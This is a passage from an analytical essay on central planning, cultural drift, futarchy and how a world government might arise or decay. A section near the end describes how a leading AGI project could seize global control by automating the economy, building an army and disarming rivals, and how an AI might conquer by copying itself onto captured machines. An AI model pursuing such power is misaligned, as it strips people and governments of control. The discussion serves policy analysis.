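No one, including a dictator, has real preferences about billions of combinations of goods. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then have to fill in the details, which also involve values. Shalizi knows of no good solution to this problem.

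Markets also weight people's wants by how much money they can spend, so rich people's whims can count for more than poor people's needs. Shalizi's remedy is to make incomes more equal, so that demand reflects need more closely.

A planner could use part of the market's method by selling consumer goods and watching what runs out, as Lange proposed. This works for shoes and beer, but it doesn't help much with research, or with how much the present generation should save for the next century, because the people who will benefit most aren't buying anything yet.

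### When people give the planner false figures

Suppose the coat factory reports that a coat takes 7 hours when it really takes 6. The best plan on these figures is about 27 coats and 27 blankets, worth 2,933 points, which is 8 percent less than society could have had. The workers finish with 27 hours to spare, but nobody investigates because the factory meets its target. Shalizi writes that there is "no good mathematical way of dealing with this".

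Soviet managers had many reasons to mislead the planners or waste materials. Yuri Maltsev, a former Soviet economist, writes in a foreword to Mises's essay that the state set each firm's profit as a percentage of its costs, so a firm that spent more earned more. Managers given targets for the number of items produced had little reason to care about quality. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2014) mentions this problem, but interprets *Red Plenty* as mostly blaming poor allocation.

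The Soviet Union never tried to plan its economy with a national computer system. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed one in 1962, but it would have cost more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the authorities refused. The Soviet record is good evidence about what happens when managers gain by lying, but it is therefore weaker evidence about what a planner with good computers could do.

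### Does AI change the answer?

Acemoglu (2023) suggests that even if Hayek was right to favour decentralization, AI may have changed the situation. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, develop this idea with a model that could describe a café chain. Each café's manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, and headquarters can coordinate the cafés. The model compares the total value the chain produces when headquarters owns the cafés with the total when the managers own them.

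If only the local manager can know the neighbourhood, the manager should own the café. An owner has more reason to acquire that knowledge, because an owner can take its benefits elsewhere if negotiations with headquarters break down. This restates Hayek's conclusion in terms of property rights. But if AI can turn the manager's knowledge into data, headquarters can have both the data and the benefits of coordination.

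Headquarters also needs to be able to process what it receives. Suppose there are N cafés and headquarters can handle only K of them. Let λ be the factor by which coordination raises the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could get alone. Under some simplifying assumptions, central ownership is certain to do better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

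With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, if headquarters can handle all of them, central control is worthwhile only when coordination raises returns by about half (λ above 1.51). If headquarters can handle only ten, coordination has to multiply returns fifteenfold. AI raises the number of cafés headquarters can handle (K), so central control is worthwhile in many more cases.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give evidence from before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake, and hand out free samples. By 1991, Walmart had a system that generated restocking orders for each store. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect some decisions to stay local. A signal from Mars can take more than 20 minutes to reach Earth, so a rover there has to make some decisions itself, and people may want human judges even if machines become better at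 judging.

The cookie chain is a weak precedent for planning an entire economy, because it could use market prices for butter, rent and labour. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a firm works only because markets outside it supply prices. Shadow prices might replace market prices in principle, but Walmart's success doesn't show that they could. The café model also covers how hard managers work but not whether they tell the truth.

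AI could also decentralize decisions. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that much unspoken knowledge is at headquarters, in the marketing and supply chain departments, while the franchise manual already spells out much of what local managers do. If AI made headquarters' knowledge available to everyone, a restaurant owner could forecast demand as well as a large chain and might not need to join one. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of firms.

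AI weakens the argument that no central office could collect or process enough facts. It could also make some lies easier to catch, since a camera and a good model might show that a coat takes 6 hours to make. But people could still hide their plans and what they would accept, and the planner's officials might have reasons to misuse the recordings.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Some critics think AI could never collect the knowledge a planner needs. Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is in trouble but couldn't list the clues. It argues that no machine could fully replace her judgment, because she lives in the community and has her reputation at stake. Arguments like this have become less convincing over time. As the institute admits, the philosopher Michael Polanyi used driving as an example of a skill that theory can't teach, and cars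 now drive themselves.

A better argument is that some facts don't exist until someone acts. Davidson distinguishes information, which people already have, from knowledge, which arises only when they buy, sell and try things. Sony's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, partly because customers had never used anything like it, but Akio Morita, one of the company's founders, launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. Selling some Walkmans settled the question of demand, which more data about customers' existing wishes would not have done.

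This shows that discovery needs trials, but the trials don't have to come from rival owners. Morita overruled his own company's research as its boss, and a state planner could do the same. Rivals give a good idea more than one chance. If Morita had given in, another company could still have made a portable player, whereas a single planner's refusal would have stopped anyone from making one. A planner could imitate this by funding many independent groups and letting each back products that the others thought foolish.

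Markets don't account for all discovery either. Farrell and Shalizi (2012) argue in *Cognitive Democracy* that prices convey well which goods are scarce, but help little in discovering new goods or new ways of organizing things. For that, people with different views also need to talk to each other. Governments have also paid for many inventions, including satellite navigation. So a planner might be able to keep invention going, provided it tolerated a lot of failure and didn't choose all the projects itself.

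### When selection stops correcting a culture

Competition also removes harmful norms, and this is harder for a central planner to replace. Norms often change for reasons unrelated to whether they help a society last, such as fashion or the example of admired people. When the world had thousands of small societies, those that adopted harmful norms tended to shrink, lose their land or copy healthier neighbours. Hanson thinks this selection has become too weak to remove harmful norms as they arise, and he calls the result cultural drift.

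Suppose a society's customs lead women to have 1.4 children on average, when 2.1 would keep the population steady. Each generation is two thirds the size of the one before, and after five generations the society has 13 percent of its original numbers. If only one tribe in a thousand had such customs, its neighbours would soon fill the land, but few neighbours are left to do so if nearly every rich country has these customs and the other countries are copying the rich ones.

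Selection hasn't stopped completely, since groups like the Hutterites still have large families and may one day outnumber everyone else. But they would then replace much of today's culture instead of repairing it. Hanson wants future people to inherit more of what people now cherish.

In the Overcoming Bias post *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, he describes two ways to keep a culture adaptive, meaning able to last and spread. "Dumb evolution" relies on selection among varied cultures that don't change too fast. "Managed evolution" relies on people who reason about where their culture is going and deliberately change it. Each comes in two versions:

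- Tradition: people follow inherited customs and discourage questions about them.
- Rationalize: people may question customs, but elites have strong incentives to find reasons for keeping them.
- Aligned Goal: society pursues something that people can treat as sacred and that also tends to keep the society adaptive. Hanson suggests medical immortality, or having a million people live in space.
- Adaption Direct: society aims at staying adaptive itself, which requires some way to measure it.

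Aligned Goal ranked first both in Hanson's poll and among the eight AI language models he asked, but this is weak evidence about what would work. Still, there is good reason to doubt the two traditional options. They preserve whatever customs a society has, which is useful only if selection has already removed the worst ones, and Hanson argues that selection no longer does this.

A society can also reach an aligned goal without achieving what the goal stands for. For example, a government could put a million people in space by taxing young families so heavily that the population on Earth collapsed. Someone would have to notice this and change the goal, but people find it hard to change a goal they hold sacred, and Hanson wants them to be ashamed to abandon it.

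### Betting on policies

Managed evolution requires a government that can tell which policies will work. For this, Hanson proposes futarchy, in which citizens choose the goals and speculators predict which policies will achieve them.

Suppose a legislature adopts an index of national welfare from 0 to 100, combining income, health, population and whatever else voters care about. Someone proposes a grant of $20,000 for every newborn child. An exchange opens two markets in a contract that, in 20 years, will pay $1 for each point on the index. Trades in one market count only if the grant becomes law, and trades in the other count only if it doesn't. Once the government has decided, the exchange cancels the trades in the market whose condition failed and returns the money.

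Leaving interest aside, suppose the contract trades at $62 in the market that assumes the grant and at $59 in the market that assumes no grant. Traders expect the grant to raise the index by three points, so it becomes law. An economist who thinks the grant would do harm, and expects it to leave the index at 55, can sell contracts at $62 and expect to make $7 on each. Unlike the coat factory, which gained by misleading the planner, a trader who bets against what he knows expects to lose money.

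Futarchy offers a way to collect scattered knowledge and reward honest predictions, two of the problems that troubled Hayek. It also relies on competition, though only among forecasters.

One technical objection is that the two prices may differ even if the policy does nothing. Suppose the grant has no effect, and the index will be 70 if the economy is strong and 50 if it is weak, with each equally likely. Traders think the grant has an 80 percent chance of passing in a strong economy and a 20 percent chance in a weak one. If it passes, there is an 80 percent chance that the economy is strong, so the contract is worth 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = $66. If it fails, the contract is worth $54. The $12 gap comes entirely from what the decision reveals about the economy. The government could avoid this by deciding a few policies by lottery and counting only the bets on those, but it would then sometimes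 have to adopt policies that looked bad.

Long delays make cultural drift a harder problem for the markets. A change in family norms might take a century to show its full effects, and few people want to tie up their money for even 20 years. Many policies would also move a national index by only a hundredth of a point, far less than the ordinary error in market prices. And if the index leaves out something people value, the markets will favour policies that sacrifice it.

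No country has governed itself this way. One of Hanson's readers prefers assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, arguing that when great leaders die or retire, people who care mostly about status often take their place. Either method would first have to be shown to work on smaller matters, by comparing places that used it with places that didn't.

### Evolving on purpose

John Stewart, a writer on evolution, is much more optimistic about conscious control. In *Evolution's Arrow* (2000), he compares blind evolution to driving blindfolded through heavy traffic. Most random changes to a complex organism are harmful, and an organism that inherits a harmful one may die of it. An animal that can imagine the results of its actions can reject a bad action without suffering the consequences.

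In *The Evolutionary Manifesto*, Stewart (2008) says that evolution took millions of generations to produce flight, while human engineers took a few centuries. He argues that people should now apply the same foresight to society as a whole. He thinks evolution favours the ability to adapt and cooperation on ever larger scales, from molecules to cells, animals and human societies. In his view, the next step would be a cooperative global society, which could easily deal with the threats of world war and global warming and could even deflect asteroids.

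Stewart wants humanity to take evolutionary success as its aim, which is close to Hanson's Adaption Direct. Both think reason could do better than blind selection. The main difference is that Hanson thinks nobody has yet shown how to govern well enough to do so.

The history of flight shows the value of both planning and competition. Engineers needed foresight to develop aircraft within a few centuries, but foresight alone didn't reveal which design would work. The US War Department paid for an aircraft by Samuel Langley, one of the country's leading scientists, and it fell into the Potomac River on 8 December 1903. Nine days later the Wright brothers, who had no government money, flew in North Carolina. If the War Department had been the only body allowed to build aircraft, powered flight would have come later.

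Stewart's historical trend has another weakness as a guide to world government. On his account, larger cooperative groups spread because they did better than smaller or less cooperative ones. A global society would have no rival groups, so the process that made earlier groups effective would not act on it. It would still face asteroids, but too rarely to learn much from them. Stewart also says that evolutionary progress need not be progress by human standards, so people might not choose even a society that succeeded in his sense.

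### What still needs rival trials

A planner with good computers and AI could probably allocate familiar goods tolerably well, especially where needs change slowly and sensors can check the figures, as in an electricity grid. The planner would still have to decide what the goods are for, but that is a political question, and markets resolve it poorly. New products and ways of living are different, because somebody has to try them before anyone knows how they will turn out.

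A planner can run many of those trials on purpose. Suppose a new way of running schools would raise a district's growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, and other factors make growth vary between districts with a standard deviation of about 1 point. If 10 districts try the new way and 10 keep the old one, the typical error in the comparison is about 0.45 points, more than twice the effect. With 200 districts on each side, the error falls to 0.1, and the planner has a reasonable chance of seeing the improvement. A planner who wants to learn therefore has to let many places remain different, including some whose methods seem wrong.

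The planner also has to accept the results of its trials. Competition removes a failing firm whether or not its owners agree, but a government can extend a failing trial, change its measure of success, or stop a trial that embarrasses someone important. Trials are more reliable if the people who judge them don't depend on the people who proposed them.

For some choices, a planner can't test alternatives side by side. They could try out a school system in 200 districts, but the world has only one atmosphere, and a world government can have only one constitution at a time.

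## What could end competition between powers

A country may fall behind its rivals if it slows its growth to protect something its people value. Assadi names three conditions that might each remove that danger. A world government could ban practices that help competitors win but that almost nobody wants. Many separate powers could agree to ban these practices and keep to the agreement. Or defence could come to require so many fewer resources than attack that each power could ignore the others.

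### Merger and conquest

A world government could form largely by consent, if governments gradually gave powers to global bodies until those bodies could enforce their own decisions. Existing bodies are far from that point. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries build civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds working on a bomb, but it has no army. Bostrom thinks a catastrophe could speed up the transfer of power, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

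Something unexpected might also end competition between powers. Assadi imagines someone in the year 600 asking whether one state would ever rule the whole Middle East and North Africa. The obvious candidates were the Byzantine and Persian empires. Islam, which did not yet exist, united most of the region within about a century.

Jean-Jacques Rousseau doubted that rulers would willingly give up their powers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), he thought only a revolution could create a European federation, and that the revolution might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages.

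The other route is conquest, which becomes possible if one country grows much faster than the rest. Assadi cites Britain, whose share of world output rose from about 1 percent to about 15 percent with the industrial revolution. He suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95 percent. But that would be a much larger rise than Britain's, whose economy grew about 17-fold relative to the rest of the world. The same relative gain from 15 percent would give a share of about 76 percent, while reaching 95 percent would require a gain of about 108-fold. That would take 158 years of growing 3 percent a year faster than everyone else, or 49 years at 10 percent faster, and other countries could copy whatever worked in that time.

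Even without a boom, a coalition that kept growing would pull far ahead if its rivals stagnated. If two coalitions start out equal, and one grows 3 percent a year for a century while the other doesn't grow, the first ends up with 95 percent of their combined output.

Even a country much richer than its rivals might not be able to conquer them. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul, so other countries have to take it more seriously than its economy alone would warrant. A reliable defence against nuclear missiles would change this. The first country to have one might conquer the world without being much richer than its rivals. If every country had one, nuclear weapons would no longer deter attacks, and the country with the best conventional forces might win.

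### Agreement among separate powers

*The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes a long disagreement among writers on global order about whether the world needs a full state or only a looser form of "governance". Assadi's second condition is the looser form, provided it is strong enough to stop competitors from doing what almost everyone dislikes.

His main example comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who showed that groups often manage shared resources without a state. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots, far enough apart that their nets didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for the starting positions, and each fisher moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves. On a larger scale,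 governments agreed to phase out CFCs, the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although no world authority could compel them.

These were fairly easy cases, because a fisher in Alanya could see who was in his spot, and no country exposed itself to invasion by giving up CFCs. Agreements to stop an arms race, or not to create minds that do nothing but work, would have to hold even when cheating might give one party control of everything.

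Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explains why sensible parties can fail to reach such agreements. War destroys things, so both sides would do better to settle beforehand on terms that reflect who would probably win. Let p be country A's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and B, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither country minds risk, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share lies between

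p − a and p + b.

In Fearon's example, two countries can divide $100 peacefully, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so both do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

One obstacle is private information. If each country is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. They could compare what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. The Japanese knew far more than the Russians about how good Japan's army had become. But the Russians had no reason to believe them, and revealing Japan's plan for winning might have ruined it. Russia made no real concessions, and Japan went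 to war.

The other obstacle is that countries can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose A and B share an income of $100 a decade for ten decades. A war costs each country $20, and the winner takes all the income from then on. They are equally strong now, but in ten years A will have a 90 percent chance of winning. An even split would give each country $500. After the first decade, however, A could expect 0.9 × 900 − 20 = $790 from fighting. It would then accept nothing less, which leaves B at most $110. Even if A gave up all of the first decade's income, B would end up with only $210. By attacking immediately, B can expect 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = $480. Both countries would prefer the even split, but nobody can hold A to it, so B attacks. Fearon thinks this is how preventive wars between rational states come about.

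He also considers disputes over things nobody can divide, such as the throne of Spain. Rivals could usually settle these disputes by paying each other or taking turns, and Powell (2006) argues that they are really commitment problems too.

### What technology might do to the two obstacles

Technology could make it easier to share some facts without revealing others. With a zero-knowledge proof, a person can show that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. A government might one day use something similar to prove that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, without revealing where they are. Reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader really is. Assadi mentions both possibilities, but he sees no good reason to be confident that technology will help honesty more than deception.

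To address the commitment problem, Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining a climate treaty deposit money in advance and lose it if they break the rules. Assadi notes that peace treaties could work the same way. In the example above, though, country A would gain $340 by abandoning the even split, since it expects $790 from fighting and only $450 from nine more decades of sharing. Its deposit would have to exceed $340, which is more than three decades of the two countries' combined income, and whoever held the money would have to be strong enough to keep it from A. Deposits should therefore work much better for fishing quotas than for the balance of power.

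Rivals might instead jointly build "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement even if the parties no longer support it. Each side would have to trust that the other had not sabotaged the design, which could be hard, as a 2015 programming contest showed. Contestants had to write software for a nuclear disarmament inspection that looked sound but secretly gave false results. The winning program could make an object with a tiny amount of fissile material pass for a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons while keeping them.

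Some writers expect AGI systems to cooperate almost perfectly, because they could show each other their code and rewrite themselves to keep their promises. Assadi is not convinced, because if these systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as readable to them as our brains are to us.

Agreement would also be easier if people wanted more compatible things. Some political disputes are about which policies work, and better evidence could shrink them. Rich people tend to care less about each extra dollar, so they have less reason to risk a fight over it. But that tendency is found in present-day humans, and long competition might favour minds that keep wanting more resources no matter how much they have.

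A very strong agreement could amount to a singleton, as with Bostrom's universal moral code. Such a code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can spot those who don't, outsiders gain by joining, and the code might spread to everyone without a government to impose it. There is therefore no sharp line between Assadi's first two conditions. For example, he can't say whether the United States was one state or many under its first, very loose constitution of the 1780s.

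As of late 2026, binding worldwide agreements cover only a few subjects. Every member of the United Nations has joined the ozone treaty, and nearly all have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and no treaty binds all the major powers on AI.

### When defence is much cheaper than attack

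For a long time, farmers couldn't reach the most remote islands, so they couldn't displace the foragers who lived there. Assadi probably has in mind the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some people still live by foraging. Because the sea protected the foragers, they didn't need an agreement with the farmers or any power over them.

Defensive advantage also helps countries that want to make agreements. Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Whether peace can last depends on how much an attacker gains by going first. Suppose again that two countries divide $100 and that war costs each $20. A deal holds only if each country's share is worth at least as much as what it could expect to get from a surprise attack.

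| Chance that the attacker wins | Value of attacking | Shares that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $10 | $10 to $90 |
| 50% | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| 60% | $40 | $40 to $60 |
| 80% | $60 | None |

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been large enough to rule out peace by itself. Even in 1914, European leaders did not conclude that it made peace impossible, though they greatly overrated the value of striking first. But a first-strike advantage does narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes misjudgements caused by private information more likely to prevent a deal.

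To end competitive pressure completely, defence would have to be far stronger than in the table's top row. A small power would need to hold out indefinitely against a power thousands of times its size. The islanders were protected only until sailors from elsewhere could reach them. The expansion of the universe should eventually put groups of galaxies beyond each other's reach, but that will take tens of billions of years. Until then, even agents willing to postpone enjoying what they value would have to keep up with everyone else, and Assadi is unsure that people would wait so long.

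Secure borders would also not end competition within each territory. A country that wanted to preserve its way of life would still have to stop its own firms, families or digital minds from eroding it through competition. To do that, it would need much the same powers over its own people that a world government would need over everyone.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

The political scientist Alexander Wendt goes much further than Assadi or Bostrom. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he guesses that a world state will emerge within one or two centuries, though his argument doesn't depend on the date.

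Part of Wendt's argument is that states without a higher authority to protect them have to arm, and any state that develops better weapons forces the others to follow. War therefore grows more destructive until no state can keep its people safe. Wendt admits this isn't enough by itself, because states that can destroy each other may prefer a nuclear standoff to giving up their independence, as they did in the Cold War.

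What he adds is a desire for recognition. People want others to treat them as equals with rights, both as individuals and as members of a nation, and some will die for it. On Wendt's view, they can't have this securely while foreign governments remain free to kill them. He describes five stages:

1. States accept no limits on what they do to each other.
2. They respect each other's right to exist, but still fight limited wars.
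3. They settle disputes peacefully, but have no duty to help a state that someone attacks.
4. They defend one another, but any of them may leave the arrangement and rearm.
5. A common authority can enforce everyone's rights.

Wendt thinks each of the first four stages leaves someone insecure and so eventually gives way. He thinks the world can slip back to an earlier stage, but not permanently. A conqueror could unite the world sooner, but the conquered peoples would keep trying to break away unless the conqueror granted them equal rights. The final state could be quite loose, with national armies and local politics. Wendt compares it to a completed European Union on a world scale.

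The great powers are the hardest part of Wendt's case, since they can already do much as they like. He argues that as destructive weapons spread, small states and groups will become able to threaten the great powers, which will then find it safer to share a government with them.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Wendt as "somewhat of an outlier" among theorists. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that very little besides death is beyond human choice. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* objects instead that political institutions depend too much on their particular histories for anyone to assume they are all heading towards one end.

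Wendt's theory is also very hard to test. Because he allows any number of reversals, no period of disunity, however long, would count against it. And great powers that felt threatened by small ones might respond with surveillance and force. Wendt would say that an empire held together this way couldn't last, but that depends on its subjects still being able to rebel and still wanting recognition. If competition had already produced workers who cared only about work, the desire that is supposed to lead to a world state might be gone. Wendt gives good reasons why people might want a world state, but these don't make one inevitable.

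### How an AI project could become a world government

A world government could also arise much faster, and without anyone setting out to create one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become one, assuming its developers can make the system do what they intend. The project has to decide whose instructions the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is its own board. The AGI then speeds up AI research so much that systems far more capable than people soon follow. With these, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project alone would decide whether to give its power away.

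Much depends on whether the leader can keep its lead. Hoffman points out in *Paths to singleton* that AI projects may earn the most by selling or renting out their best work, which would help rivals keep pace. Ideas also leak, and it is easier to copy something that works than to discover it. But if the important advances stay inside one project, that project could stop selling, devote all its AI to improving itself, and gain a permanent lead.

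Conquest might also benefit an AI more than it benefits people. Strong countries often trade with weak ones because war is expensive and destroys much of what they would gain, including people's ability and willingness to work. An AI could instead copy itself onto captured computers. Its victims might rig their machines to become useless if captured, or they might negotiate. In one of Hoffman's examples, an AI with 30 percent of two parties' combined resources surrenders. In return, the winner rewrites its own aims so that it spends up to 30 percent of the combined resources on what the loser wanted.

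Forethought thinks a private company is less likely to end up ruling the world than a government or a coalition of governments, because the company's own government could see what was happening and take it over. Rival countries might restrain a single government's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition would be harder to restrain, since it could include the whole chip supply chain.

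Even so, when Forethought considers this danger alone, it tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies to a single government, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. It would also make the arrangements temporary, with a set date for renegotiating them, and fix each country's share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could take control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens.

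Forethought also wants countries outside the project to receive large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their independence. But these assurances face a severe form of Fearon's commitment problem. In the earlier example, B attacked because its chance of winning was about to fall from 50 percent to 10 percent. A country watching a rival approach superhuman AI might expect its own chance to fall almost to zero, and it would find any promise from the rival hard to believe. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to this case and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Outsiders would have better reason to trust a deal that gave them some real control over the project before it succeeded.

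### Putting a number on it

Assadi combines his three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

He gives no figures of his own. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 percent chance that no world government forms. If none does, there is a 70 percent chance that strong agreement also fails, and if both are missing, an 80 percent chance that defence has no strong advantage. The bound is then 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336. A 20 percent chance that humanity dies out first would lower it to 0.336 × 0.8, or about 0.27. Assadi would make the same adjustment for the chance that uncontrolled AI takes over.

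He concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs could dismiss an evolutionary future. This is a little too strong. Being more than 99 percent sure of a world government would put the bound below 1 percent, but so would thinking each condition is about 79 percent likely if the earlier ones fail. Plenty of people hold views that firm about politics. But someone who gives each condition an even chance still gets a bound of 12.5 percent.

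Assadi acknowledges that the bound holds only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. It may not be certain, because with only a few great powers left, luck or habit could matter more than competitive pressure. Fairly good treaties and fairly good defences might also prevent such a future together, even if neither would alone. Assadi could reply that "strong" means strong enough to prevent it. That would rescue the formula but make its probabilities much harder to estimate, because nobody could tell whether a treaty was strong until they saw what it prevented.

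Conversely, a world government might still fail to choose the future. It could misjudge the results of its policies, let harmful competition continue, or break up after a few centuries. Assadi says only that a world government would make escape possible.

We can allow for both problems by replacing the bound with an estimate. Let N be the probability that all three conditions are missing, r the chance of an evolutionary future in that case, and s the chance of one when at least one condition is present. Then

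P(evolutionary future) = N × r + (1 − N) × s.

With N = 0.336, the results are:

| r | s | Estimate | With a 20% chance of earlier extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

The first row is Assadi's bound. On these figures, at least one condition is present in about two thirds of futures, so a change in s moves the estimate twice as far as an equal change in r. For someone who expects a world government to form, how well it would govern therefore matters more than what would happen without one.

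## What would happen inside a world government without rivals

A world government would have no rivals to overtake or replace it, but some of its ministries, parties, regions and families would still grow at the expense of others. In the Price equation, a population of one has no variation, so selection between governments would stop. Selection among the government's parts would continue, and it could change the government as a whole even if nobody wanted the change.

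### Rivalry among offices and factions

Suppose 5 percent of a world government's staff work in departments that are unusually good at winning larger budgets, and these departments grow 2 percent a year faster than the others. After about 149 years, they employ half the staff. A department might win money without being useful, by exaggerating the problem it exists to solve or by hiring the children of the people who set budgets. Factions can also spread by promoting their own members, and a doctrine can spread if its believers run the colleges where officials train.

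National governments have these troubles too, but they face competition from other countries. A country whose army mainly serves its own officers may lose a war, and one whose ministries waste half the taxes they collect may lose its best-paid workers to a neighbouring country. These pressures are slow and crude, but they limit how long a government can go on serving itself. In a world government, only people inside it could impose that limit.

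A world government's leaders might get little warning that they needed to act. In *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability*, Lawson and Oak (2014) modelled a state as a set of factions that can either accept the existing order or rebel at some cost. In the model, a little dissatisfaction usually did no harm, but it could set off a sudden collapse once enough political inequality had built up. The state was least stable when its leaders were most powerful. Lawson and Oak lacked precise data to test the model against, and checked only how far its results depended on its assumptions. The model is still a reason not to assume that a government is stable because it is calm and powerful.

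### How bodies restrain their own parts

An animal's body has a similar problem, because its genes and cells could often gain by multiplying at the body's expense. Evolution has produced several defences against this.

One defence is a fair division of genes. Most animals carry two versions of each gene, and each version normally has an even chance of being the one that goes into an egg or sperm. A gene can therefore usually become more common only by helping the whole body to have more young. But some genes are passed on more than half the time. Male house mice with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype often pass it to 90 percent or more of their young, although mice that inherit two copies usually die before birth or, if male, are sterile.

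Most animals also have a separate germ line, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, which separates from the rest of the body early in life. A liver cell that divides faster than its neighbours may take over part of the liver, but it passes no genes to the next generation. Each new body grows from a single fertilized egg, so its cells start with almost identical genes and there is little variation among them for selection to act on.

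Bodies also police their cells. A cell with badly damaged DNA usually stops dividing or destroys itself, and immune cells kill many of those that don't. Honeybee workers similarly eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so the queen produces nearly all of the hive's offspring.

Cancer begins when a line of cells gets past these defences. A mutation lets one cell keep dividing when it should have stopped. Some of its descendants acquire further mutations that speed up their division or hide them from the immune system, and these cells leave the most copies. Ordinary natural selection can therefore favour cells that will kill the body they live in. Most cancers die with their host, but one contagious tumour has spread from dog to dog for thousands of years.

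Governments have tried comparable restraints. Filling offices by lottery makes it harder for anyone to treat a post as private property. Chinese emperors employed eunuchs partly because a eunuch could not father a rival dynasty, a restraint that crudely resembles a separate germ line. Auditors and courts do the policing. These restraints fail too. Late in the Tang dynasty, eunuchs formed a faction despite having no children, commanded the palace army, and chose several of the emperors.

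The body's defences work as well as they do because selection among bodies has tested them for hundreds of millions of years. Animals that died of cancer before they could breed left no young. Elephants have far more cells than people, so there are more chances for one to go wrong. But they also have about 20 copies of a gene that helps to stop damaged cells, while people have one. A world government's constitution could not improve in this way, because there would be only one. Its designers could learn from the history of nations, but they would have to predict how those lessons applied to a government without neighbours.

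### Only one planet to practise on

Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, make a related argument about the global environment. They think people cooperate well within groups largely because groups have competed with each other. Groups that organized hunting, irrigation or industry more effectively grew and spread. Societies tend to make rules for protecting a resource after they have learned to exploit it, and those rules work best within the society that makes them. For example, people built whaling ships before they signed whaling treaties, and fines for pollution are stronger within nations than between them.

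Selection could produce laws and technologies that protect a whole planet only if it acted on many global societies, each in control of its own planet. Those that ruined their planets would die out, and the rest would spread. Earth has many competing societies, but as Waring and colleagues write, "we have only one patch". Selection here acts on nations and companies, and it tends to favour those that take more from their shared environment.

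It also acts much faster on companies than on nations. Waring and colleagues cite estimates of about 200 nations, with a generation time of some 250 years, and 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. By these figures, fewer than one nation is replaced in a typical year, compared with more than 15 million companies. A nation has a reason to protect the farmland and water inside its borders, but a company can often move elsewhere.

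Waring and colleagues accept that global cooperation is possible, and count the ozone treaty as an example. They also admit that models of how groups come to manage resources leave out human foresight. But they argue that people would have to build global institutions by planning, with selection working against them. They describe the theory as new and untested. Its most alarming predictions, such as human extinction through war between ever more aggressive groups, concern the very distant future.

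The argument still applies once a world government exists. Such a government would probably inherit the habits of its founding states, which selection would have shaped to compete with other states rather than to look after a planet by themselves.

### Hanson's argument from rot

Even a world government that started well might get worse with age. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that some kinds of system keep improving while others grow rigid and eventually fail, and he asks which kind global governance is.

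Hanson's clearest example of rot is software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines and customers, parts that were once separate come to depend on each other, so each change requires more changes elsewhere. Programmers can tidy up the structure, which they call refactoring, but Hanson says this helps only for a while. They almost always end up replacing a large system with a new one written from scratch.

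A simple model shows why the trouble can become severe quite suddenly. Suppose each part of a program affects k other parts, and a change in one part forces a change in each of these with probability p. The first change then causes kp further changes on average, each of those causes kp more, and the expected total is

1 + kp + (kp)² + (kp)³ + … = 1/(1 − kp), as long as kp is less than 1.

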